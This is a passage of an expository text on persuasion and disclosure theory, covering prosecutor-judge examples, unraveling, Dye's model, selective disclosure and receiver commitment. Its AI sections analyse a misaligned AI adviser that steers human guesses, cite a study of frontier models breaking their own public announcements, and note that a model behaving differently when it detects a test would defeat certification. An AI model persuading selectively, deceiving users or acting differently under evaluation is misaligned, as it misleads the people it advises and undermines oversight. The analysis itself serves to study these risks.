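The ceiling is lowest for receivers who start skeptical and demand strong evidence. Suppose someone believes that one in 100 strangers who ask for money has a genuine emergency, and pays only when 95 percent sure. This person will pay at most about one in 95 of them, however good their stories are, and at most 5 percent of the payments will go to frauds. The ceiling offers little protection to a receiver who is already close to acting. If the receiver's prior is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, a sender can get the action 90 percent of the time.

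Even when the ceiling is low, a sender who reaches many people can persuade many of them. With a prior of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5, a sender who approaches a million people can get 20,000 of them to act, half of them wrongly. If many more than 20,000 acted, some of them must have misjudged the sender's strategy or acted below their own threshold.

### How to find the sender's best rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the sender's best rule with a geometric method called *concavification*. With two states it has four steps.

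1. For each belief μ that the receiver might hold, plot v(μ), the sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on that belief. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on.
2. Choose one posterior below the prior and one above it, and draw a straight line between the points on the graph at those two beliefs. Bayes plausibility requires the posteriors to average to the prior, so the height of the line at the prior is the sender's expected payoff from producing them. Posteriors of 0.2 and 0.6, for instance, would have to occur with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the prosecutor would get 0.25.
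3. Find the line that is highest at the prior. Doing this for every possible prior traces out a new curve V, the *concave closure* of v, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below v. For the prosecutor, V(μ) is 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 after that, so at the prior of 0.3 his best payoff is 0.6.
4. Read off the posteriors at the two ends of the best line, which here are 0 and 0.5, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives the investigation that produces them. The chance that it incriminates an innocent person is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 3/7.

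The sender gains from persuasion exactly when V lies above v at the prior. If v is concave, no line rises above it, and the sender does best to reveal nothing. If v is strictly convex, the longest lines are the highest, so the sender reveals everything. The prosecutor's step function is neither, and he reveals only part of what he could. When the receiver has finitely many actions, the sender almost always gains, as long as there is some possible news it would choose to share. Convincing good news has to be balanced by bad news, but the bad news often does the sender no harm. The judge would have acquitted without an investigation, so the prosecutor loses nothing when his investigation clears people.

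Kamenica and Gentzkow also give an example in which the sender reveals either everything or nothing. A politician wants to choose the policy ω that is best for society, which lies between 0 and 1. A lobbyist who can commission a study wants the policy αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is an extreme target above 1 and α is the weight the lobbyist places on the socially best policy. Both have squared losses, so the politician picks the expected value of ω. Apart from terms whose average no study can change, the lobbyist's payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of that expected value. A more revealing study spreads out the politician's expectations, which raises their average square. The lobbyist therefore commissions a fully revealing study if α is above one half and commissions no study if α is below one half. The value of ω* doesn't affect this choice, because the terms that contain it have the same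 average whatever the study reveals.

Industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry more than independent ones do, which this model does not predict. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that sponsors may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs may differ from the model's.

The roofer's ideal also depends on the facts, rising one for one with the rot. His expected loss is the homeowner's plus b², so the rule that is best for her is also best for him. With a bias of 0.4, he could tell her nothing credible by cheap talk. If he could commit, he would report every roof exactly, and her expected loss would fall from 0.083 to zero. Commitment thus helps this homeowner but not the judge, who faces a sender with the same aim in every state.

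### A prosecutor who can rewrite the report

If the prosecutor can write whatever he likes after seeing the result, he will report that every defendant is guilty. The judge learns nothing from this, remains 30 percent sure of guilt and acquits everyone, so convictions fall from 60 in 100 to none. As with the unbound dealer, a richer set of messages would not help him. In the geometric picture, a sender with the same aim in every state must get the same payoff from every message it sends, so it can use only flat lines. No flat line above zero passes over the prosecutor's prior. The judge is still right 70 times in 100, so she is no worse off without the prosecutor's commitment.

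Between these extremes, a sender may be bound by its commitment only some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who publicly commissions a report and announces the rule for producing it. With probability χ, which measures the sender's *credibility*, the report follows that rule. Otherwise the sender sees the state and chooses what the report says. The receiver cannot tell which has happened.

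If the prosecutor's credibility is 0.8, he rewrites one report in five, always to say "guilty". This incriminates 14 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge will convict on a "guilty" report as long as no more than 30 innocent defendants are incriminated in all, so the official investigation can incriminate 16 of the other 56, or two in seven instead of the three in seven possible without interference. The more accurate investigation offsets the interference, and the prosecutor still gets 60 convictions. At a credibility of 4/7, or about 0.57, interference alone incriminates 30 innocent people, so the official investigation has to be perfect. Below that, even a perfect investigation cannot make a "guilty" report convincing, and the judge acquits everyone.

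Convictions therefore drop from 60 to zero at a single point. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a *collapse of trust*. They prove that one occurs, at some prior and some level of credibility, whenever revealing some state would rule out the sender's best outcome. Such drops almost never happen just below full credibility, so slight doubts about commitment rarely change the model's predictions much.

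The judge's payoff is the same at every level of credibility, but other receivers can gain when the sender becomes less credible. In another example from the same paper, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is good, no investment if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is bad, and a small investment otherwise.

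| Chance that the bank's report follows the rule | Best report for the leader | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right three times in four | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | Always right | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | None | 1 | 0.25 |

When the leader is fully credible, she keeps bad news vague so that the firm still makes a small investment after hearing it. If she can interfere with the report one time in three, good news from such a report no longer justifies a large investment. She therefore commissions a perfect report, and the firm profits from the extra accuracy. Lipnowski and colleagues call this *productive mistrust*. It occurs only if the sender would otherwise keep some bad news vague. The prosecutor's investigation already leaves no doubt about the innocence of anyone it clears, so the judge has nothing to gain from trusting the prosecutor less.

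### How much a human can gain from a misaligned AI

In Yachbes and Tardos's model of AI advice, a human guesses each bit of an n-bit string and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the string and scores a point each time the human guesses 1. If the bits are independent, the AI can use the prosecutor's strategy on each bit separately. The human then guesses 1 as often as the ceiling allows on every bit, and gets exactly the same payoff as from guessing on the prior alone.

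Correlation between the bits limits the AI, because a message that persuades the human about one bit may reveal another. In the paper's six-bit example, five of the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the sixth is 1 with probability 0.4. A human who ignores the AI expects to get 3.1 bits right. If the AI could reach the ceiling on every bit, the human would guess 1 on 5.8 bits on average, but the correlations reduce this to 5. The human gains the 0.8 difference in correct guesses, for an expected score of 3.9. This is 39/31 of the payoff from ignoring the AI, though an honest AI would raise the score to 6.

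The proof that the human's payoff never exceeds 3/2 of the prior payoff starts by bounding the combined score of the human and the AI, which is at most two points on a bit that is 1 and at most one point on a bit that is 0. A higher guaranteed score for the AI therefore lowers the maximum the human can score.

The AI can always get a good deal by a simple trick. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the human both strings without saying which is real. Wherever the strings differ, the human is equally unsure between 0 and 1 and, breaking ties in the AI's favor, guesses 1. An AI that optimizes does at least this well. If R₀ is the human's prior payoff, combining this with the limit on the joint score gives

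human's payoff ≤ (n + R₀)/2

The human therefore gains at most half the gap between the prior payoff and a perfect score. Someone who would get 90 bits in 100 right alone can expect at most 95 with this AI's advice. Guessing the likelier value of each bit already gets at least half of them right on average, so R₀ is at least n/2 and the expected payoff with advice is at most 3/2 of R₀. The highest possible ratio of the payoff with advice to R₀ is somewhere between 39/31 and 3/2. The limit is tighter when the bits are close to independent. If every string has at least 95 percent of the probability it would have under independence, the human gains at most 0.05 × n points.

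A human who listens to the AI and knows its rule therefore expects to score between the prior payoff, R₀, and (n + R₀)/2. The upper limit applies to an AI whose preferred guesses don't depend on the string. An AI whose aims depended on the facts, as the roofer's do, might reveal everything.

### Whether an AI system can commit

Researchers disagree on whether Bayesian persuasion or cheap talk better describes AI advisers. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), AI designers commit to rules for continuing any conversation, and the user knows the rules. The paper interprets commitment as fixing a language model version's weights and deploying it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses cheap talk instead, because language models give advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders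 have verified.

Part of the disagreement is about who the sender is. Collina and colleagues mainly mean the company, which chooses the weights before it knows what any particular user will ask. Hasani Balyani and colleagues mean the model in the middle of a conversation. A model with fixed weights can still select, case by case, the message that best serves its goal. Its rule is then fixed, but it is the same rule followed by the prosecutor who reports that everyone is guilty. To gain what a bound prosecutor gains, the company would have to train a model that sometimes gives advice against the company's interest, and users would have to know how often it does so, which they cannot learn just from the weights being fixed.

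Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, split the usual commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver knows how the sender gathered its information, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender cannot misreport it. They show that a sender can often do as well with only the third. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it only if at least 75 percent sure that it is good, so the probability of adoption can be at most two-thirds. The seller privately runs as many trials as it can, a number the buyer doesn't know, and shows the buyer one result, choosing a favorable one if there is any.

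Suppose a seller can always run one private trial, and after each trial has a 50% chance of being able to run another. If good products always pass and bad ones pass one trial in five, a bad product passes at least once a third of the time. A seller who must disclose a single public trial would choose one that bad products pass a third of the time, so the private seller does equally well. An AI that backs its claims with evidence users can check might therefore persuade as effectively as a sender who must disclose its results, even if nobody knows the AI's weights or what it left out.

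An AI could also announce its rule. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models do this within the conversation, for example by stating that a seller of bad cars lies 80 percent of the time. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader and was explicitly given the payoffs and priors, the receiving models accepted 98 percent of proposals if it included explicit calculations of this kind, compared with 58 percent under a simple baseline. But nothing forces the persuader to follow the rule it announces, so a rational receiver should treat the announcement as cheap talk.

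Evidence from other games gives little reason to trust such announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models state a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plan already included more than 90 percent of departures from the announcement. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

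A receiver who wrongly believes that the sender is committed can do worse than one who ignores the sender's reports. Suppose the judge thinks that the prosecutor always reports the result of his original investigation, but he changes one report in five to "guilty". Out of 100 defendants, she hears "guilty" about 68, of whom 38 are innocent. She convicts all 68 and reaches the right verdict in 62 cases, compared with 70 if she ignored the reports and acquitted everyone. If he changes every report to "guilty", she is right in only 30.

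A record of past reports, matched with the truth about each defendant, would correct her mistake by showing that fewer than half of the people reported guilty were guilty, and she would stop convicting. She would not need to know which reports the prosecutor had rewritten. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, develop this idea for recommendation systems whose users can't see the rule or whether the system is bound by it. A trusted certifier publishes a sample of recommendations along with the true states. The user starts with a finite list of possible systems and learns from the sample how much to rely on each recommendation. If the sample does not justify following the recommendations, the channel is closed and the user acts on their prior beliefs.

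A sample of limited size can pass this test reliably only if the user does strictly better by following the recommendations than by doing otherwise. The prosecutor's best rule leaves the judge indifferent after a "guilty" report, so to be confident of passing, he would have to incriminate fewer innocent people, and she would then gain from listening. Zhang and Li assume that the sender cannot influence the sample and that the system in use is the one the certifier sampled. If a developer changed the model afterwards, or if the model answered differently when it detected a test, users could no longer use the record to judge how far to trust its advice.

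## Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

Without commitment, the judge learned nothing from the prosecutor's words because he could write whatever he liked. Under verifiable disclosure, the prosecutor still makes no promises about what he will reveal, but he cannot forge evidence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a rational receiver can then learn everything, even from a sender who would prefer to reveal nothing.

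### How silence comes to mean the worst

A van dealer has a mechanic's report that grades a van from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. He can show buyers the report or withhold it, but he can't alter it. Buyers know he has it, and they pay the grade they expect, in thousands of dollars. If they inferred nothing about the grade from his silence, they would pay $3,000 when he withheld the report. Dealers with a 4 or a 5 would then earn more by showing theirs, so buyers have to reconsider which dealers stay silent.

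| Grades that buyers expect among silent dealers | Price without a report | Grades that dealers would now rather show |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

This chain of inferences is called *unraveling*. Buyers reason through it before anyone speaks, so every dealer shows his report except perhaps one with a 1, who gets the same price either way. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran a laboratory game with the same five levels and found that receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information.

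The reasoning also works for a continuous range of values. In Jiang's *Module 4*, a set of Duke University course slides, a firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the price of a silent firm falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and on toward zero. The price can't settle above zero, because the best silent firm would then have to be worth no more than the average silent firm, which is possible only if all silent firms are worth the same.

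Senders can also be vague. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". A skeptical buyer therefore takes every statement to describe the worst case in which it would still be true. Buyers can work this out from what the seller wants, without any experience with the seller, which matters when a product or a kind of adviser is new.

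Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman with many pieces of data. The salesman can always prove everything he knows, so he never chooses a report that gives the buyer a lower estimate than the full data would. By Bayes plausibility, the buyer's estimates must equal the truth on average. Since they are never too low, they can't be too high either, so every report conveys all that matters to the buyer.

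Babbling is no longer an equilibrium once the receiver has to respond sensibly to proof. Milgrom rules out a buyer who ignores every report, because it would be foolish to ignore one that settles the question. Skepticism also protects a buyer who has misjudged the dealer. A buyer who always assumes the worst case consistent with the evidence never overpays for a van, whatever the dealer's strategy, but may refuse a fair price for a good one.

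For the market to unravel completely, the receiver must know that the sender has evidence and which way the sender is biased. Disclosure must also be free, and the receiver must be able to check what the sender says.

### A sender who may have nothing to show

Some senders have no evidence to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold forecasts that would move their firm's share price without affecting its earnings. In the model named after him, the receiver can't distinguish a sender who is hiding evidence from one who has none, and senders without evidence can't prove that they have none.

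Suppose a van's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and half of all dealers have a report that states it. Let y be the price of a van without a report. A dealer with a report shows it if the value is above y and hides it otherwise. Buyers then see no report from two groups. Dealers who have none make up half of all dealers, and their vans are worth 1/2 on average. Dealers hiding a report make up y/2 of all dealers, and their vans are worth y/2 on average. The price must equal the average value across both groups:

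y = (½ × ½ + y/2 × y/2) ÷ (½ + y/2)

This simplifies to y² + 2y − 1 = 0, so y is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Out of 1,000 dealers, 293 show a report, 207 hide one and 500 have none. The hidden reports describe vans worth 0.207 on average, which sell for twice that. Buyers break even, so the cost falls on dealers without a report, who get 0.414 for vans worth 0.5 on average.

Even a small chance that a dealer has no report lets other dealers withhold unfavorable ones. If p is that chance, dealers withhold reports on vans worth less than √p/(1 + √p). This cutoff is 0.24 when one dealer in ten has no report, and it is still 0.09 when only one in a hundred has none.

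Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes that the equilibrium price is the lowest average value that silent firms can have under any disclosure policy. Hiding one more report lowers the silent group's average only if the van is worth less than that average, and in equilibrium dealers already hide all such reports. A buyer who pays 0.414 for a van without a report therefore can't lose money on average, whichever reports dealers hide. The buyer needs to know how often dealers have reports, but not their strategy for disclosing them.

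Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether a firm has received information. But a sender who expects receivers to find out whether it has evidence may avoid getting any. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) models a sender for whom certifying evidence is costly. If the receiver can see the sender's search for evidence, the sender learns effectively nothing in every equilibrium. The receiver then can't hold silence against the sender, since both know that the sender has nothing to withhold.

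### When disclosure costs something

Showing a report may cost the dealer money or reveal something useful to his competitors. If the cost is c, he shows the report only when the van's value minus c is at least the price he would get by staying silent. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the vans sold without a report are those below a cutoff T, and they are worth T/2 on average. A dealer whose van is worth exactly T is indifferent between showing the report and staying silent, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, vans worth less than 0.2 are sold without a report for 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody shows a report.

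Buyers again pay the right price on average. The dealers lose, because disclosure costs them money without changing the average price of a van. Smith points out that they would prefer to commit to never disclosing anything.

In the standard model, any positive cost of disclosure leaves some values hidden, but *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that full disclosure survives small costs if receivers process information imperfectly. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), costs vary at random, and full disclosure may coexist with an equilibrium in which some senders stay silent. The fully revealing equilibrium then fails Farrell's test, which proved too strict for cheap talk. Smith shows that when there are two equilibria, no sender does worse in the one with less disclosure, and some do better.

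### A sender whose aims are unclear

A buyer assumes the worst about a silent dealer because the buyer knows what the dealer wants to hide. Suppose instead that a product reviewer has tested a van and is equally likely to be working for its manufacturer or for a rival. The manufacturer's reviewer wants buyers to estimate the van's value as high, and the rival's wants a low estimate. The value is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reviewer can either publish the test or say nothing.

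In equilibrium, the manufacturer's reviewer publishes values above 1/2 and the rival's reviewer publishes values below 1/2. Half of all test results go unpublished, even though everyone knows the tests exist and publishing them is free. Silence doesn't change the buyer's estimate, because a withheld result is as likely to be good as bad. If nine reviewers in ten worked for the manufacturer, the buyer would estimate the value at 0.25 after silence, and three results in ten would go unpublished.

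*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender always prefers the wrong one. Whichever action the receiver takes after a completely vague message, the senders for whom that action is wrong will want to send that message. No skeptical reading of the message deters every sender from using it, so no equilibrium is close to full disclosure.

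### Receivers who use the truth to bargain

Ali and colleagues also study receivers who use what they learn to bargain harder. In their model, the sender is a customer and the receiver is a shop. The customer knows what a product is worth to them, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and can prove facts about this value before the shop names a price. A customer who reveals everything is charged their full value and gains nothing, so no customer is eager to prove their exact value, and the chain of inferences never starts.

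If customers reveal nothing, the shop does best with a price of 1/2. Half of them buy, the average customer gains 1/8 and the shop earns 1/4 per customer. If each customer instead proves only which band their value falls in (1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4 and so on), the shop does best by charging the lowest value in each band, so everyone buys. The average customer then gains 1/6 and the shop earns 1/3, so both do better than with no disclosure. If a customer offers any other proof, the shop assumes the highest value consistent with it, so the customer has no reason to offer it.

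There are many other equilibria. Ali and colleagues prove that, in games like this one, disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any pair of payoffs that a sender with full commitment could produce. The shop never earns less than 1/4, the payoff from acting on its prior alone, but its skepticism no longer guarantees that it learns the truth.

### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman contrasts a claim about a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The doctor's claim is cheap talk, because "best" is too vague to test and the listener might need years of medical training to understand the evidence.

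A *warranty* can sometimes replace a claim that buyers can't check. A dealer may be unable to prove how well a van is built, but everyone can see whether it breaks down. If he fully compensates the buyer for breakdowns, the buyer no longer has to know the van's quality. A dealer who would gain by offering only a partial warranty must expect his van to break down fairly often, because a dealer with a reliable van would earn more by offering a full one. Buyers can therefore treat the partial warranty as a warning and refuse it. Grossman assumes that buyers dislike risk and that their driving doesn't affect breakdowns.

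Evidence may also prove too little. In *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, Wu (2022) describes a job applicant who has a 1/2 chance of being unskilled, a 1/4 chance of being a financial analyst and a 1/4 chance of being an accountant. A degree proves that the applicant is skilled but not in which field. The firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from a bad hire, and every applicant prefers finance. In the best equilibrium, both analysts and accountants show the degree. Analysts ask for finance, while accountants ask for either job with equal probability. The firm expects to gain 1/8. It would gain nothing if applicants could only talk, and 1/2 if it could see everyone's skills.

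### True facts, favorably chosen

A sender may know thousands of true facts and show only the ones that help its case. Milgrom's full-disclosure result assumes that a buyer can check a seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The seller then shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is more favorable than the least favorable one shown.

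Suppose a van's value is the average of several test scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the dealer shows only the best score, 0.9. The other scores are between 0 and 0.9, so their expected average is 0.45.

| Number of tests | Buyer's estimate after seeing a best score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.45 |

The buyer's estimate before seeing any scores was 0.5, so the same true fact can raise it a lot or lower it slightly. A seller who shows only the best of 100 scores doesn't deceive a buyer who knows there were 100, but the buyer learns very little, because almost any van would have one excellent score among so many.

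The buyer's task is much harder if they don't know the number of tests. Suppose there are either two or 100, with equal probability, and the buyer expects the dealer to show the best score. A 0.9 almost certainly comes from a dealer with two scores, because one with 100 would nearly always have something better, so the buyer's estimate is 0.67. A 0.99 probably comes from a dealer with 100 scores, so the estimate is only 0.51. A dealer with 100 scores would therefore rather show a 0.9 than a 0.99, contrary to what the buyer expects. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds a similar pattern in another model, where senders in equilibrium use messages that look worse than others they could have sent. It also finds that, in several such models, full disclosure fails when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more.

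This uncertainty favors senders who are good at searching. If 70 percent of the facts about a good product are favorable, but only 30 percent of those about a bad one are, a seller who knows ten facts about the good product can show about seven favorable ones, and so can a seller who finds 23 facts about the bad one. A receiver who sees only those seven can't tell the products apart. Finding the most persuasive selection may be difficult, but a more capable sender can search further.

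In Dye's model, senders disclose a wider range of results as they become more likely to have evidence. But more evidence doesn't always make senders more open. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) considers agents whose successors are uncertain about what information the agents could have had. In some equilibria, agents disclose only the strongest possible signal.

### Verification without commitment

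Verifiability helps the receiver most when the sender can't commit. Suppose the prosecutor knows, and can prove, whether each defendant is guilty. As before, 30 defendants in 100 are guilty, and the judge convicts when she is at least 50 percent sure of guilt.

| | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecutor can lie** | 0 convictions, 70 correct verdicts | 60 convictions, 70 correct verdicts |
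| **Prosecutor can withhold but not lie** | 30 convictions, 100 correct verdicts | 60 convictions, 70 correct verdicts |

If the prosecutor can neither lie nor commit, he proves guilt whenever he can, and the judge acquits everyone else. If he can commit, he announces that he will prove the innocence of 40 innocent defendants and say nothing about the other 60, half of whom are guilty. The judge convicts all 60, because she can infer from his rule what his silence means. Verification alone raises her score from 70 to 100, and commitment lowers it back to 70. In Wu's hiring example, too, the firm's gain of 1/8 falls to zero if the applicant can commit to the rule that is best for applicants.

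Senders may be worse off because they can't commit to staying silent. With the payoffs that Jin and colleagues used, a sender averages about 49 points per round under full disclosure but would average about 57 if the receiver learned nothing and always guessed 3. The receiver gets 110 points under full disclosure and about 81 without any information.

Stronger proof can benefit both sender and receiver when the sender chooses in secret what to learn. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives an example in which the state that favors the sender has a prior probability of 0.25. The sender gets 1 if the receiver's posterior is at least 0.4 and 3 if it is at least 0.8. If the sender can prove only that the probability is at least 0.5, the receiver assumes that it is exactly 0.5, because the sender has no reason to look for stronger evidence. The sender's average payoff is then 0.5.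 If the sender can also prove a probability of at least 0.9, it looks for evidence that strong. Its average payoff rises to 0.83, close to the 0.94 it would get with commitment, and the receiver becomes better informed. Escudé also finds that with two states, if the only claim the sender can prove is that the favorable state is certain, the sender investigates fully and reveals what it finds, so the receiver learns everything.

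### What an AI sender's claims would need

These results apply to an AI adviser only if users can check what it tells them. Users can rerun a calculation or find a quotation in the original document, so this kind of evidence is like the diamond's weight. A claim that one product is the best choice is like the doctor's boast, even if it comes with detailed reasoning. If the AI can fabricate documents or images that users can't distinguish from real ones, its evidence becomes cheap talk too. The company that runs the AI could offer something like Grossman's warranty by compensating users when the AI's advice leads to a bad outcome that both sides can observe.

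Users also need to know what evidence the AI had. In Dye's model, even a 1 percent chance that the sender has no evidence lets the sender hide the worst 9 percent of values, and an AI that says it found nothing relevant can't easily prove it. A reliable record of the AI's searches and the documents it opened would let users ask why it left something out. The record would also have to show how much the AI looked through, because seven favorable facts are stronger evidence if they were chosen from ten than from 10,000. An AI that knows users will see the record may search less, so users would do better to specify which searches it must run.

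The user must also know whose interests the AI serves. If it might be promoting either of two rival products, the user can't tell whether its silence about one of them hides favorable or unfavorable evidence.

When the sender is much more capable, the receiver may also not know what information could be missing. Grossman's buyer knows that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, so he can ask why it has no label. But a user who has never heard of a particular defect won't notice that the AI failed to mention it, even if everything the AI said was true and easy to check.

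## A receiver who commits to a rule before listening

A sender such as a prosecutor or a roofer can count on the receiver to do whatever looks best after hearing the message. A sender who chooses what evidence to produce can therefore produce just enough to persuade the receiver. The receiver may gain by giving up this flexibility and announcing a rule for its actions before the sender decides what to find out or say. Something outside the conversation, such as a statute or a contract, holds the receiver to that rule.

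### A standard of proof set in advance

The judge convicts when she is at least 50 percent sure of guilt, so the prosecutor makes her exactly that sure. Suppose a statute forbids her to convict unless guilt is at least 90 percent likely, and the prosecutor knows this before he designs his investigation. He then gets about 33 convictions in 100, as he would from a judge who thought convicting an innocent person was nine times as bad as freeing a guilty one. But this judge values verdicts as before, so she gains from the better evidence and is right about 97 times in 100 instead of 70.

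| Standard of proof | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

As long as the prosecutor believes the judge will follow the rule, she loses nothing by following it. His evidence leaves her either certain of innocence or 90 percent sure of guilt, and in both cases the rule requires the verdict she would choose anyway.

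The judge's commitment is weak if only her own word binds her. Suppose she announces the 0.9 standard, and the prosecutor still presents an investigation that incriminates 50 defendants, 30 of them guilty. She is now 60 percent sure of each one's guilt. If she keeps her word, she acquits everyone and is right 70 times in 100. If she relaxes the rule, she is right 80 times. A prosecutor who foresees this will ignore the announcement and supply evidence that leaves her barely more than 50 percent sure. A sender skilled in argument could easily make the case for an exception, because it could truthfully tell her that the exception would produce better verdicts.

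*Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser, 2022) suggests that precedent, or a reputation for being tough on prosecutors, could bind a judge. Standing firm against the 0.6 investigation loses her ten correct verdicts in 100. If later prosecutors believe her as a result, she gets about 27 more verdicts right in every later 100 than she would with evidence that only just persuades her.

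A receiver can also set a condition on the sender's whole strategy. In *Information Bargaining*, the receiver may announce that it will ignore every signal unless it can expect some minimum payoff from the sender's rule. The prosecutor gets no convictions if the judge ignores him, so he would agree even to a perfect investigation if he believed the threat.

A standard can be too strict. Suppose no forensic method can make anyone more than 80 percent sure of guilt. Under the 0.9 rule the judge never convicts and is right 70 times in 100, compared with 92.5 under a 0.8 rule. A strict standard can also discourage the prosecutor from investigating. If investigating 100 defendants costs him as much as 40 convictions are worth, he won't do it under the 0.9 standard, which brings him only 33. The strictest standard under which he will still investigate is 0.75, which brings him 40 convictions, and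 the judge is then right 90 times.

Preusser studies a prosecutor who gathers evidence in secret and spends more to get more revealing evidence. If the judge cannot commit to a rule in advance, she typically does no better than if she had never consulted him. Under her best binding rule, she acquits when guilt is only slightly more likely than her own threshold for conviction. She may also convict, with some probability, defendants whom the evidence suggests are innocent, because the prosecutor needs some reward for investigating. Preusser considers that much commitment unrealistic.

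### Resistance that costs something

A receiver that has no statute to bind it may still be able to attach a penalty to taking the action the sender favors. For instance, a politician can publicly promise to end a tax break, so that she loses credibility if lobbyists persuade her to keep it. *Resisting persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2021) shows that such a penalty can improve the receiver's payoff if it is random, but not if it is fixed.

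Suppose convicting reduces the judge's payoff by κ, where κ is between 0 and 1. At a posterior of μ, her expected payoff is μ − κ if she convicts and 1 − μ if she acquits, so she convicts when μ is at least t = (1 + κ)/2. When κ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.9, and the prosecutor supplies the same evidence as under the statute. The gain then disappears in four steps.

1. With a prior of p, the judge convicts a share p/t of defendants, and p/t − p of these convictions are wrong.
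2. Her payoff is the share of correct verdicts minus the costs she pays: 1 − (p/t − p) − κp/t.
3. Collecting terms gives 1 + p − (1 + κ)p/t.
4. Since 1 + κ equals 2t, the last term is 2p, and her payoff is 1 − p.

Whatever the cost κ of a conviction, the judge's payoff is the same as it would be if she had only her prior. The prosecutor always stops at the point where the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so she does no better than if she acquitted everyone, which would have no cost and make her right in 70 of 100 cases. With κ = 0.8, for example, she gets 96.7 verdicts right but loses 0.8 for each of 33.3 convictions, or 26.7 in all, which leaves her with 70.

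If the judge owed the 0.8 penalty only for convicting on evidence weaker than 0.9, she would keep the whole gain, because she would never want to break the rule and so would never pay. But whoever collects this penalty must know how strong the evidence was, while collecting a penalty for every conviction requires knowing only the verdict. A reward for acquitting would also help. In a 2017 working paper on the same model, Tsakas and colleagues show that the reward raises the receiver's payoff by its full amount, however large the cost of convicting that comes with it, as long as perfect evidence could still persuade her.

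To see how a random cost helps, suppose the judge asks for a legal opinion that will arrive after the prosecutor has designed his investigation. Her cost per conviction is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The prosecutor has two sensible options. He can incriminate 60 defendants with evidence that makes her 50 percent sure of their guilt, but she convicts them only if the cost is 0, so he expects 30 convictions. Or he can produce perfect evidence, which incriminates 30 defendants, and she convicts them at either cost. He expects 30 convictions either way, and the model assumes that he then picks the option she prefers, which is perfect evidence. She gets every verdict right, and her convictions cost her 15 on average, which leaves her with an expected payoff of 85.

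With a fixed cost, the prosecutor never supplies better evidence than the judge needs. With a random cost, his evidence has to persuade her even at the highest cost she might draw, so she gains whenever she draws a lower one. Spreading the cost over a range helps further. In the best scheme, it is zero half the time and otherwise equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The prosecutor still supplies perfect evidence, the average cost falls to a quarter, and the judge gets 92.5. If the prosecutor learned the cost before choosing his evidence, he would tailor the evidence to it and she would be back at 70.

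Costly attention can have a similar effect. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) describes a class of cases in which senders reveal more to a receiver with a small cost of paying attention than to one who can listen for free. If the sender knows the cost exactly, however, the extra information may only offset that cost. For example, a judge might be right in 70 of 100 cases without following the investigation, and lose the equivalent of five correct verdicts by following it. She will follow it only if it makes her right at least 75 times, so the prosecutor will provide just enough information for her to reach 75.

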